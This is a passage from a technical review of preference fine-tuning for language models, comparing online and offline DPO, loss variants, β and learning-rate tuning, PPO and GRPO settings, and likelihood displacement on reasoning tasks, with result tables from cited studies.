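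Online policies wrote better answers than offline policies. Another possible explanation was that the preference model was better than the policies at telling good answers from bad. But the policies that were better at this did not write better answers. Offline policies classified 60–70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies classified slightly under 50% correctly. Scaling the policy up to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap in answer quality only slowly.

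Offline training improved when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model. This fits Xu and colleagues' safety results and suggests that a team using DPO should generate pairs with its own model instead of downloading them. The experiment matched runs by KL divergence, not by compute, so it doesn't show that online training gives better results for the same compute.

If the difference comes from fresh answers, DPO should catch up when it gets them too. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, a Google study by Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), provides some evidence for this. It compared 17 algorithms on a 2-billion-parameter model in over 3,500 runs, with the same search over settings for each. Its version of DPO, which collected new preferences during training, finished in the top group with IPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and a method that imitates the best of several answers, while PPO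 did not. The order within the group means little, because each win rate came from 200 prompts and the judging model was right only about 70% of the time. Errors at that rate would turn a true win rate of 60% into a measured 54%.

### How much the choice of loss matters

A team that chooses direct optimisation still has dozens of loss functions to pick from. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared 20 of them, including plain DPO, as part of a study of about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models. The models trained on pairs of their own answers to GSM8K maths problems, so the study tests correctness more than how well models match human preferences.

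At 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs per variant, plain DPO averaged 49.8%. No variant was significantly better, and only SimPO, at 38.2%, was significantly worse. This is good evidence against large gains but weak evidence against small ones. ORPO averaged 53.9%, about four points above DPO, but the difference was not significant because Li used a strict threshold to allow for 19 comparisons. Scores varied by about two points from run to run, so a variant would typically have needed to beat DPO by five or six points to reach significance. Li estimates that the choice of loss function changes scores by about one point, which seems low given these results. Still, the results give a team no reason to try variants before it has improved its data.

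Li also compared the main methods at several sizes. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent. Strict scoring counts a correct answer only if it is in the expected format, while flexible scoring also accepts other formats.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | not given |
| SFT | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
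| DPO | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.2 | not tested | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| GRPO | 58.0 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

On strict scoring, SimPO ranked worst at 1.5 billion parameters and best at 7 billion. Li attributes the reversal to model size and recommends SimPO for models with at least 7 billion parameters. But on flexible scoring, DPO ranked first at 7 billion and SimPO fourth of the five trained models, so SimPO seems to have been best at formatting its answers.

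Formatting distorts the 3-billion-parameter results even more. Before training, that model scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring. SFT and DPO raised the strict score but lowered the flexible score to about 44% and 43% respectively, so whether training appears to help depends on the scoring method.

Other features of the design weaken the ranking. Every method used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but the best rates in Spangher and colleagues' search differed by a factor of ten between algorithms. SimPO's settings were especially odd. With a scale factor of 0.1 and a target γ of 0.5, the chosen answer's tokens would have to be about 150 times as probable, on average, as the rejected answer's to reach the target. These settings may explain SimPO's poor results in the smaller models.

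A bug also kept the training data in the same order whatever the random seed. Li fixed it and repeated runs on the smaller models but not at 7 billion parameters, where each score is in effect a single run. SimPO's strict lead over DPO at that size is two points on 1,319 problems, which could easily be chance.

Li then tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, without further training. The gap between the best and worst of five methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH, which is within the margin of error. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task the model trains on. That is plausible, but the GSM8K gap falls to 8.9 points without SimPO, and similar MATH scores might only mean that none of this training taught the models much about harder mathematics.

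GRPO led DPO by the remaining 8.9 points. It trained on fresh answers, each checked automatically, so its lead is further evidence for online training but not for learned reward models. (A later section compares offline, semi-online and online DPO on mathematics.) Online training was also more prone to failure. CISPO, a variant of GRPO with a different loss, scored 5.2%, far below the untrained model.

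### When users' prompts differ from the training data

A policy may have to answer prompts unlike those in its preference data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. A language model judged how often each policy's summary was better than the human-written one. These are the win rates for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent:

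| Training data | DPO, Reddit | DPO, news | GRPO, Reddit | GRPO, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 89.9 | 58.1 | 62.6 | 58.8 |
| News examples added to SFT | 87.7 | 68.5 | 67.9 | 60.7 |
| News pairs made with a stronger model | 95.8 | 78.5 | 87.2 | 80.2 |

With Reddit data alone, DPO and GRPO did almost equally well on news in a comparison by Karouzos and colleagues. DPO's win rate fell by 32 points between Reddit and news, while GRPO's fell by only 4 because it had gained much less on Reddit. They describe offline methods as brittle because of DPO's larger drop, but a team choosing between these two policies would have little reason to prefer GRPO, even for news.

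Data from the new domain made a much larger difference than the choice of algorithm. Training on preference pairs from news articles raised DPO's win rate on news from 58.1% to 78.5%. These pairs required no human labels, because each used a stronger model's summary as the chosen answer and the original human summary as the rejected one. Pairs made the same way from Reddit posts raised the win rate on news only to 62.9%, so most of the gain came from the subject matter and not from the stronger model's writing. A tenth of the news pairs worked almost as well as all of them.

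The synthetic pairs made the policy's answers more uniform. About 10% of the DPO policy's summaries followed a template like "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of the human ones. On a measure of how much answers to the same prompt varied in meaning, offline methods trained on synthetic pairs scored 0.07–0.08, while the online methods PPO and GRPO scored 0.22 and 0.25. This greater variety is a better argument for online training than the smaller drop between domains, at least for creative work. The win rates didn't reveal the uniformity because each summary was fluent when judged separately.

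### What open models use, and how to choose

Published recipes don't consistently favour either method. Lambert describes DPO as one of several interchangeable optimisers in a process with many rounds of feedback and training. Meta trained Llama 3 this way, and NVIDIA has used RLHF for chat in some models and a DPO-based stage in another. These recipes show what experienced teams found workable, but it is hard to compare the methods directly because developers rarely publish the same model trained both ways.

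For most teams, plain DPO on pairs from their own model is a sensible baseline. Reinforcement learning is worth adding if it beats that baseline on evaluations that don't use the reward model. Some conditions favour one route more clearly:

| Condition | Route |
|---|---|
| Another model wrote the answers in the dataset | SFT on the chosen answers, then DPO |
| The team can generate answers and has a reliable judge | Iterative or online DPO |
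| The team has a well-tested reward model, many unlabelled prompts and experience with reinforcement learning | PPO or GRPO, especially for coding and reasoning |
| A program can check the answers | Reinforcement learning with that check as the reward |
| Users' prompts differ from the labelled ones | New data for those prompts first, then either route |
| Users need varied answers | PPO or GRPO, with variety measured separately from win rate |
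| The only labels are ratings of single answers | KTO |

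## Setting β, the learning rate and other parameters

Before DPO training, a team has to choose β, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the data. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. β is supposed to set how far the policy can end up from the reference model, but in DPO it also changes the size of each update, so a team can't tune β and the learning rate separately.

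### β also changes the step size

For a pair with margin m, the DPO gradient has size β × σ(−βm). At the start of training m is 0, so the size is β/2, and halving β halves the first update. A lower β in theory lets the policy move further, but it also slows the movement, so the policy may not get further within a limited number of training steps.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, works out which effect wins. Suppose that learning from a pair effectively stops once its gradient falls to a small tolerance τ. The tolerance stands for everything that ends learning in practice, such as noise in the gradients, a decaying learning rate and the limited number of steps. The stopping condition is

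β × σ(−βm) = τ

Writing out the logistic function and solving for the margin gives

m = log(β/τ − 1) / β

This is positive only if β is greater than 2τ. With τ = 0.0006, the formula gives these values:

| β | Gradient at the start | Margin at which learning stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| 0.0012 | 0.0006 | 0 |
| 0.0015 | 0.00075 | 270 |
| 0.0020 | 0.0010 | 424 |
| 0.0028 | 0.0014 | 464 |
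| 0.010 | 0.005 | 275 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 51 |

Below β = 0.0012, the gradient is smaller than the tolerance τ from the first step, so the policy learns almost nothing. The policy moves furthest when β is about 4.6τ, or 0.0028. Above that, the gradient starts larger but falls below τ at a smaller margin, so the policy stays closer to the reference model, as the usual account of β predicts.

Kruzhilov observed this pattern when training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3 data with plain gradient descent. At the smallest values of β, the policy barely moved. The final KL divergence was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01. The tolerance of about 0.0006 comes from the same experiment, so the position of the peak isn't independent evidence for the formula, although the shape of the curve is. Kruzhilov also fitted the curve's scale to the measured margins, so the margins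 in the table are meaningful only relative to one another. A different learning rate or training length would change τ and move the peak, so 0.0028 is not a recommended setting.

Most teams train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. This largely cancels out a constant factor in the gradient, such as β. β's effect on learning speed is therefore clearest under plain gradient descent, but Kruzhilov found that very small values of β still slowed learning with AdamW.

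DPO losses can't be compared across values of β, whichever optimiser is used, because the loss for a pair depends only on the product of β and the margin m. A pair with βm = 0.5 has a loss of 0.47 whether β is 0.01 and the margin 50, or β is 0.02 and the margin 25. Kruzhilov trained two policies on UltraFeedback, one with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, the other with twice the β and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but one policy had moved about three times as far from the reference model in KL divergence, and their win rates on a chat benchmark differed by about 14 percentage points.

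Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β and subtract a constant:

normalised loss = (1/β) × log( (1 + e^(−βm)) / 2 )

The gradient now has size σ(−βm), which is 1/2 at the start for any β. The loss has the same minimum as before. Under plain gradient descent, multiplying the old learning rate by β reproduces the old updates. For example, a rate of 0.001 at β = 0.01 becomes 0.00001. With Adam, the old learning rate is a better starting point because Adam mostly cancels the change in gradient scale. The change makes runs easier to compare, but Kruzhilov found no significant difference in quality over eight paired runs on HelpSteer3. All these experiments used models of up to 4 billion parameters and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

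### How much the settings matter

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of DPO's settings. The researchers trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on about 259,000 preference pairs from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, an open dataset. They trained every model with the same nine combinations of three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and three values of β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04), plus up to nine others chosen for its size. All runs used AdamW, a batch size of 128 and one pass over the data. The researchers scored each resulting model on four chat benchmarks, judged by a language model, and seven benchmarks with fixed answers, such as mathematics and common-sense questions.

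At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings differed by 295 Elo points, which means the better policy would win about 84.5% of comparisons. The whole gain from DPO over the SFT model was 176 points, equivalent to winning 73.3%. The worst settings produced policies that rated below the SFT model.

A team would normally choose the setting with the lowest validation loss, the loss on held-out pairs, but Mahadik and colleagues found that this loss hardly predicted quality. They scored each choice from 0, for the best setting in the grid, to 1, for the worst. Choosing by lowest validation loss scored 0.62 on average for chat and 0.50 for the fixed-answer benchmarks. Choosing at random would average about 0.5 if the settings' scores were evenly spread. For the smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst for chat.

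Part of this failure is to be expected, since losses aren't comparable across values of β. But it persisted when the researchers compared only learning rates at the same β. The rank correlation between low loss and overall quality then ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on the model. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.)

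Downstream benchmarks are a better guide, but the best setting depends on which benchmarks the team cares about. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ was best for chat and one five times higher was best for the fixed-answer benchmarks, both at β = 0.01. Settings that did well on one chat benchmark mostly did well on the others, with average correlations of 0.47 to 0.84. The correlations were weaker among the fixed-answer benchmarks, averaging −0.10 to 0.27, which isn't surprising because they test very different skills. For chat, two judge models gave almost identical rankings of the settings when the model being tuned had 1.7 billion parameters or more, but their rankings differed at 0.6 billion.

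### Whether settings carry over

Settings tuned on a small model may not work well on a large one, although reusing them would save a lot of compute. In Mahadik and colleagues' chat results, the nine shared settings ranked similarly on the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, as they did across the three larger models, but every correlation between a smaller and a larger model was negative. On all eleven benchmarks combined, the best setting at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst of the shared settings at 4 billion. The best learning rate for chat generally fell with model size, but it rose between the two smallest models, so the trend isn't a reliable guide to the best rate at an untested size.

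How well a setting worked also depended on the dataset. The researchers repeated the nine shared settings on UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT models. The table shows how the best setting from Dolci performed on UltraFeedback, again from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). It also gives the average training cost of one setting and the rank correlation between scores after about 30% of a run and at the end.

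| Model size | Settings tested on Dolci | H100 GPU-hours per setting | Correlation of scores at 30% with final scores | Dolci's best setting on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 10 | 23 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 10 | 32 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 4B | 18 | 99 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 8B | 15 | 105 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 17 | 165 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the setting that worked best on Dolci worked worst on UltraFeedback. The larger models did better with higher learning rates on UltraFeedback. One possible reason is that those runs had only 469 steps, compared with 2,031 on Dolci, so the policy needed larger updates to move as far. Run length may therefore matter as much as the content of the data.

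The correlations at 30% are more encouraging. At 4 billion parameters, the best setting at that point was also the best at the end. The signal was weaker for the largest model, so a team should keep several candidates at this stage.

The study's main weakness is that it trained each setting with only one random seed, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Several of the best settings were also at the edge of the grid. On all eleven benchmarks combined, β = 0.01 was best at every model size on Dolci, but it was the lowest value tested on every model, so even lower values might have been better. The study used only one other dataset, and the three Llama models the researchers added are too few to show whether the trend with size holds outside Qwen3.

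Developers of open models have also found that learning rates don't transfer between model families. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than a similar recipe had used for Llama 3.1. The team tried five rates for DPO, from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, and 2 × 10⁻⁶ worked best.

### Narrow bands and misleading margins

The best value of β may lie in a narrow range that a coarse search would miss. *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) tested 13 values between 0.0005 and 0.1 on three models with 7 billion parameters. Each run used LoRA for 200 steps with a batch size of 4. Pollanen measured whether the model assigned higher probability to the right answers than to the wrong ones on short test questions. For Mistral 7B, the average score on logic questions was above zero only at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, and slightly negative at 0.009. The other two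 models had no such band.

This is weak evidence for a sharp threshold. The logic score covers only three questions, and the positive values in the band were 0.04 to 0.16. At β = 0.006, scores from five random seeds had a standard deviation of about 0.13, so a different seed could easily change the sign, and Pollanen reports that it sometimes did. A single run therefore can't distinguish between neighbouring values of β.

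Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, provide better evidence that Mistral 7B is sensitive to β. They trained the model on UltraFeedback and scored it on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. Only β = 0.01 worked fairly well, and some other values made the model score lower than it had after SFT, even though the training curves looked similar. They were arguing for their own method, which needs less tuning, but their result is consistent with Mahadik and colleagues' findings.

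Pollanen also found that the DPO margin can be a misleading measure of progress. Across the 13 values of β, Llama 2's final margin had a correlation of −0.91 with its logic score, so the settings that separated chosen from rejected answers more strongly tended to score worse on logic. For Mistral, the correlation was 0.27. Three logic questions are too few to show that larger margins damage reasoning in general, but a team should still test the abilities it wants to keep before choosing the run with the largest margin.

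Another of Pollanen's experiments suggests that starting with a high β can do lasting harm. Mistral models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 at β = 0.01 scored −0.12 on logic, while models trained only for 200 steps at β = 0.01 scored 0.29. But the extra training could explain the difference, because the experiment included no models trained for 400 steps at β = 0.01.

DPO isn't always this sensitive. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), the learning rate and β made little difference when a small model learned to detect paraphrases. The chosen answer in that task was the correct label and the rejected answer was the wrong one, so the policy could go wrong in far fewer ways than when it writes whole answers.

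### Whether other losses are easier to tune

A method whose best result is slightly worse may still suit a team that can do only a few training runs. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, compared DPO, SimPO and a length-normalised version of DPO over a grid of settings. The length-normalised version divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens. They trained Phi-3 Medium on one safety dataset, tested it on prompts from another and scored its answers with a reward model.

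DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO had almost the same average score at their best settings. DPO's scores dropped more sharply away from its best settings, and many of its runs did not improve on the SFT model. The other two methods had better average results across the grid, so a team that tried only a few settings would probably have done better with either of them.

This conclusion depends on the ranges the researchers chose. They tested DPO with β from 0.01 to 0.5, and later studies found the best results at the bottom of that range. A grid concentrated on lower values might have made DPO look more robust. They also tested 24 combinations of SimPO's two parameters, against five values of β for DPO, which gave SimPO more chances of a good result. Ahrabian and colleagues recommend length-normalised DPO over SimPO when drifting from the starting model would be harmful, because SimPO has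 no reference model to limit that drift.

Length normalisation also changes the scale of β. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) used β = 5 with this version of the loss, which would be an extreme value in plain DPO. If both answers in a pair have 200 tokens, dividing by length makes β = 5 equivalent to 5/200, or 0.025, in plain DPO. Readers therefore need to know the exact loss to interpret a published value of β.

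### Settings for PPO

PPO has more settings than DPO, and some of them interact with the reward model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) tested many of them one at a time on a 7-billion-parameter policy. Basic PPO raised the reward, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the answers to be better, and the answers became longer and more alike. The most effective changes were normalising and clipping the rewards, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05. Clipping kept training stable for a while, but longer runs also needed the penalty. An entropy bonus could have a similar effect but was very sensitive to its setting.

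Reward normalisation and the KL weight β have to be set together, because the optimal policy depends on the reward divided by β. If a new reward model's scores are ten times as spread out, the same β makes the KL penalty effectively ten times weaker. Without normalisation, a β from another team's recipe is therefore of little use. Normalising subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so that β has a similar effect from one reward model to the next.

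This probably explains some of the disagreement between published values. Ouyang and colleagues found that weights around 0.01 to 0.02 worked best, and that 0 and 2 both worked poorly. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) used 0.02 for a reward model trained on human labels and 0.002 for one trained on simulated labels. It notes that the right value depends on the scale of the rewards and on when training stops. In *SALSA* (2024), PPO worked best at 0.2 and produced gibberish at 0.01. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports a grid search over the main settings, in which rewards rose as the weight fell from 0.3 to 0.05. The reward model assigned those rewards, however, so higher rewards don't necessarily mean better answers. The table shows how much the main settings varied across these studies.

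| Source | KL weight | Policy's learning rate | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 128 |
| *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* | 0.05 to 0.3 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 512 |
| *AlpacaFarm* | 0.002 or 0.02 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 512 |
| *SALSA*, 7B models | 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 |

Most current implementations keep the KL weight fixed throughout training, according to Lambert, whereas early ones adjusted it to reach a target divergence.

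In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), the KL weight and batch size were the most important settings for keeping PPO stable. Small batches make updates noisier. If the software normalises advantages within each batch, small batches also make the average and standard deviation it uses unreliable. Training in *AlpacaFarm* was unstable until advantages were normalised over all 512 answers in a step.

The critic needs its own learning rate, usually higher than the policy's, because its predictions have to keep up as the policy changes. *Turn-PPO* (2025) reports that training on tasks with many turns stalled or diverged unless the critic's rate was about five to ten times the policy's. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* used a critic rate about three times the policy's. It recommends training the critic alone for a while before PPO starts, so that the first policy updates don't rely on poor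 predictions.

GRPO has no critic to tune. In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) varied its other settings one at a time, training a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. The learning rate mattered most, with the best results at 10⁻⁶, and the KL weight mattered least. However, they tested only KL weights between 0.0005 and 0.005, and they based the reward on checking the answers. A policy trained against a learned reward model can gain more reward by drifting from the reference model, so this result doesn't justify neglecting the KL weight in preference fine-tuning.

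Chen and colleagues also used small models to choose settings for larger ones, and their results seem to contradict Mahadik and colleagues'. They ranked five random settings on a 0.5-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter one, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90. With only five settings, a random ordering would match at least that well about 4% of the time. Their search also covered a 200-fold range of learning rates, whereas Mahadik and colleagues' shared settings covered a four-fold range. A small model may be good enough to rule out disastrous settings but not to choose between reasonable ones. Even in Chen and colleagues' experiments, learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁶ sometimes looked good on the small model but caused the large one to overfit.

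### A tuning procedure and its cost

For DPO, this evidence supports a search on the target model and data, using short runs to eliminate most settings:

1. Choose the evaluation before training anything. For a chat model, this means several chat benchmarks or comparisons with the SFT model, plus tests of any skills the policy must not lose. Validation loss and margin are useful for spotting broken runs but not for choosing between working ones.
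2. Fix the exact loss, the batch size and the number of passes over the data, because changing any of these later can change the best β and learning rate.
3. Try three learning rates with three values of β. When training all the weights with AdamW, reasonable starting points are 5 × 10⁻⁷, 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the learning rate and 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for β.
4. Stop each run at 30% and evaluate it. The learning rate should follow the schedule for a full run, as it did in Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, and not decay to zero at the 30% point.
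5. If the best setting is at the edge of the grid, add about three settings beyond that edge and run them to 30% as well.
6. Continue the best three runs to the end from their saved checkpoints.
7. Repeat the best two with a new random seed. If the order changes, the difference between them is probably too small to matter.

The nine short runs use as much compute as 2.7 full runs, the three extra short runs use 0.9, finishing three runs uses 2.1 and the two repeats use 2, for a total of 7.7 full runs. Training all twelve settings to the end and repeating two would take 14. At Mahadik and colleagues' average of 165 GPU-hours for the 14-billion-parameter model, the first approach takes about 1,270 GPU-hours instead of 2,310.

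A team with less compute can drop the repeats and test fewer settings. Software that uses earlier results to choose the next setting is unlikely to help at that scale. In Mahadik and colleagues' simulations, several such methods beat random search with a budget of about 16 full runs, but none did with a budget of about two.

The same procedure works for PPO and GRPO, with a few changes. The team should normalise the rewards first and use as large a batch as its hardware can handle, then search over the learning rate and KL weight together. It can also stop failing runs automatically. Chen and colleagues ended a run if, for five steps in a row, the KL divergence grew by more than 15% per step or the reward fell by more than 10% per step. Nobody has tested whether scores at 30% predict the final ranking as well for learned reward models as they do for DPO. Over-optimisation tends to appear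 late, so a team should be more cautious about relying on early results.

Evaluation adds to the compute required. Mahadik and colleagues' DPO runs took 8,454 H100 GPU-hours in total, and evaluating them took another 3,395, partly because the team tested many intermediate checkpoints with two judges. Ahrabian and colleagues' experiments used roughly 86,000 GPU-hours. A developer tuning one model needs far less, but each candidate takes more compute as model size increases. For the 32-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* (2025), a sweep over DPO learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs for each run. If the runs were parallel and each lasted the full 18 hours, each learning rate took about 1,150 GPU-hours, or $2,300 at the $2 per hour that the model's developers assume.

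## Preference fine-tuning for reasoning tasks

In mathematics, programming and web search, a model has to complete a long chain of steps, and the result is usually either right or wrong. A preference pair puts one label on the whole chain. Plain DPO has sometimes made models worse at such tasks, and it can widen the margin between the correct and incorrect solutions while making the correct one less likely.

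### One label for many steps

In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total. A correct solution calculates 24 for May and adds it to 48 to get 72. An incorrect solution might also calculate 24 for May but then subtract it from 48, and the two could be identical until the last line.

When two solutions open identically, the shared tokens have the same probabilities in both and cancel out of DPO's margin, but tokens after the first difference generally do not. If the rejected solution goes wrong at token 120 and then continues with 200 tokens of sound algebra, DPO lowers the probability of the algebra along with the mistake. Much of the same algebra may appear in the chosen solution, and because the surrounding text is nearly the same, making the algebra less likely in one solution tends to make it less likely in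 the other.

*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measured this conflict. The updates from preferred and rejected answers opposed each other much more strongly on MATH problems than on HH-RLHF dialogues or film reviews. The updates also differed in strength. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its raw score, the value the model converts into a probability, is 1 minus that probability, so it is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.9 for a token with probability 0.1. The gradients of incorrect solutions therefore grow as training makes those solutions less likely, and on MATH they were consistently larger than the gradients of correct solutions.

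Pairs that differ by a single token cause another problem. *As Simple as Fine-tuning* (2024) describes a model that already gives the right token a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05. The difference in log-probability is only 2.8 (the paper's figure of 1.2 matches base-10 logarithms). If the reference model gave the two tokens equal probabilities, the gradient weight at β = 0.1 would still be 0.43, close to its starting value of 0.5. The right token's probability has little room to rise, so any large increase in the margin must come from lowering the wrong one's. A higher β would end learning sooner on such pairs, but the policy would learn too little from pairs with less overlap.

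Search agents have the longest chains. In *Bathys*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained two agents to answer hard questions by searching the web. After SFT, the smaller agent averaged about 62 rounds per question, and a single label of "desirable" or "undesirable" covered all of those rounds.

### When the correct solution becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two log-ratios, so −10 and −15 give the same loss as the +2 and −3 in the earlier worked example. But at −10 the correct solution is about 22,000 times less likely than under the reference model, whereas at +2 it is about 7 times as likely. Over a solution of 200 tokens, a log-ratio of −10 lowers the typical token's probability by only about 5%, so no single token need look unusual.

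Pal and colleagues drew attention to this failure in *Smaug* (February 2024). They suspected that pairs with a small edit distance (a few changes turn one answer into the other) caused it. Their remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty when the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference model.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called the failure *likelihood displacement* and studied where the lost probability goes. They called the displacement benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

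They found both kinds even when training on one prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the tokens that gained most were variants of "Yes" without the capital letter or with a space in front. When they trained the much smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

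This can happen because of how models represent words. Suppose two numbers describe each word, one for how negative it is and one for how emphatic, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (2, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). The model scores a word by multiplying these numbers by the matching numbers in its internal state and adding the results. To favour "No" over "Never", DPO moves the state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (−1, −1). This changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +1. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows as intended, but only the score of "Yes" rises. Real models use thousands of numbers per word, but Razin and colleagues prove that the same mechanism operates in a simplified model of training.

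For longer answers, they derived a similarity score called CHES from the model's internal states. Let H be the sum of the state vectors over all the tokens in an answer. Then

CHES = H(chosen) · H(rejected) − H(chosen) · H(chosen)

A higher CHES score predicts more displacement. To test this, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The chosen answers' probabilities fell further in groups with higher CHES. Edit distance did not predict the falls, which counts against Pal and colleagues' explanation for chat data. Edit distance may matter more in mathematics, where pairs can be almost identical.

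Razin and colleagues found that safety training with DPO can make a model refuse fewer unsafe prompts. They had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, labelled refusals as better, and trained the model on these pairs. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so DPO was mostly lowering the probability of one refusal in favour of a very similar one. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop.

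They also point out that DPO often improves general instruction-following, so displacement is probably harmless in many of those cases. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, give a reason to expect more harm in reasoning tasks. A conversational prompt has many other good answers that could gain the probability the preferred answer loses, but a mathematics problem has far more wrong solutions than right ones.

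### Adding a likelihood term

The most direct remedy is to reward the policy for keeping the correct solution likely. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, added the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen solution to the DPO loss:

loss = DPO loss − α × log π(chosen) / (number of tokens in the chosen solution)

The experiments used α = 1 and β = 0.1. For a solution of 200 tokens, the added term pushes up the chosen solution's log-probability with a strength of 1/200, or 0.005. DPO's push starts at 0.05, ten times as strong, but weakens as the margin grows. Beyond a margin of about 29, the added term is stronger, so it has most influence on pairs that DPO has largely learned.

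Pang and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B Chat and the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K. In each round, the current model wrote 30 solutions per problem, and they matched correct solutions with incorrect ones to make 55,000–60,000 pairs. They trained the model on these pairs, using the round's starting model as the reference model, and began the next round with the trained model. They did the same for MATH, with slightly different settings. The table gives accuracy in percent.

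| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 |
| Plain DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 |
| With likelihood term, round 1 | 73.1 | 17.7 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 19.9 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 20.8 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | not run |

Plain DPO did worse than SFT on the chosen solutions alone. On GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less likely during plain DPO but more likely with the added term. Running SFT before plain DPO was no substitute for that term, reaching only 60.3% on GSM8K. Repeated rounds also helped, and not only by supplying more data, since doubling the number of pairs in a single round gave just 74.8%.

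Later results are less favourable to the added term. Oh and colleagues trained three newer models on their own solutions to MATH problems, eight per problem, and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.8 | 43.6 | 29.6 |
| SFT | 40.8 | 45.7 | 29.0 |
| Plain DPO | 47.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 |
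| DPO with likelihood term | 45.3 | 45.7 | 29.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 44.9 | 47.2 | 25.0 |
| KTO | 46.2 | 46.4 | 29.3 |
| Oh and colleagues' method | 51.8 | 49.4 | 30.9 |

Plain DPO raised the first model's score by nine points and beat both of the losses designed to fix it. DPO-Positive scored higher than plain DPO on the second model but much lower on the third. It seems that plain DPO doesn't have to fail at mathematics, and that the same fix can help one model and hurt another.

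Oh and colleagues' own method weakens training against an incorrect solution before that solution becomes very unlikely. It predicts the policy's later probabilities by extrapolating the change in the policy's raw scores since training began, then weights each solution's gradient by its predicted probability. Most of the improvement came from the weights on incorrect solutions, which fits the paper's explanation of the problem.

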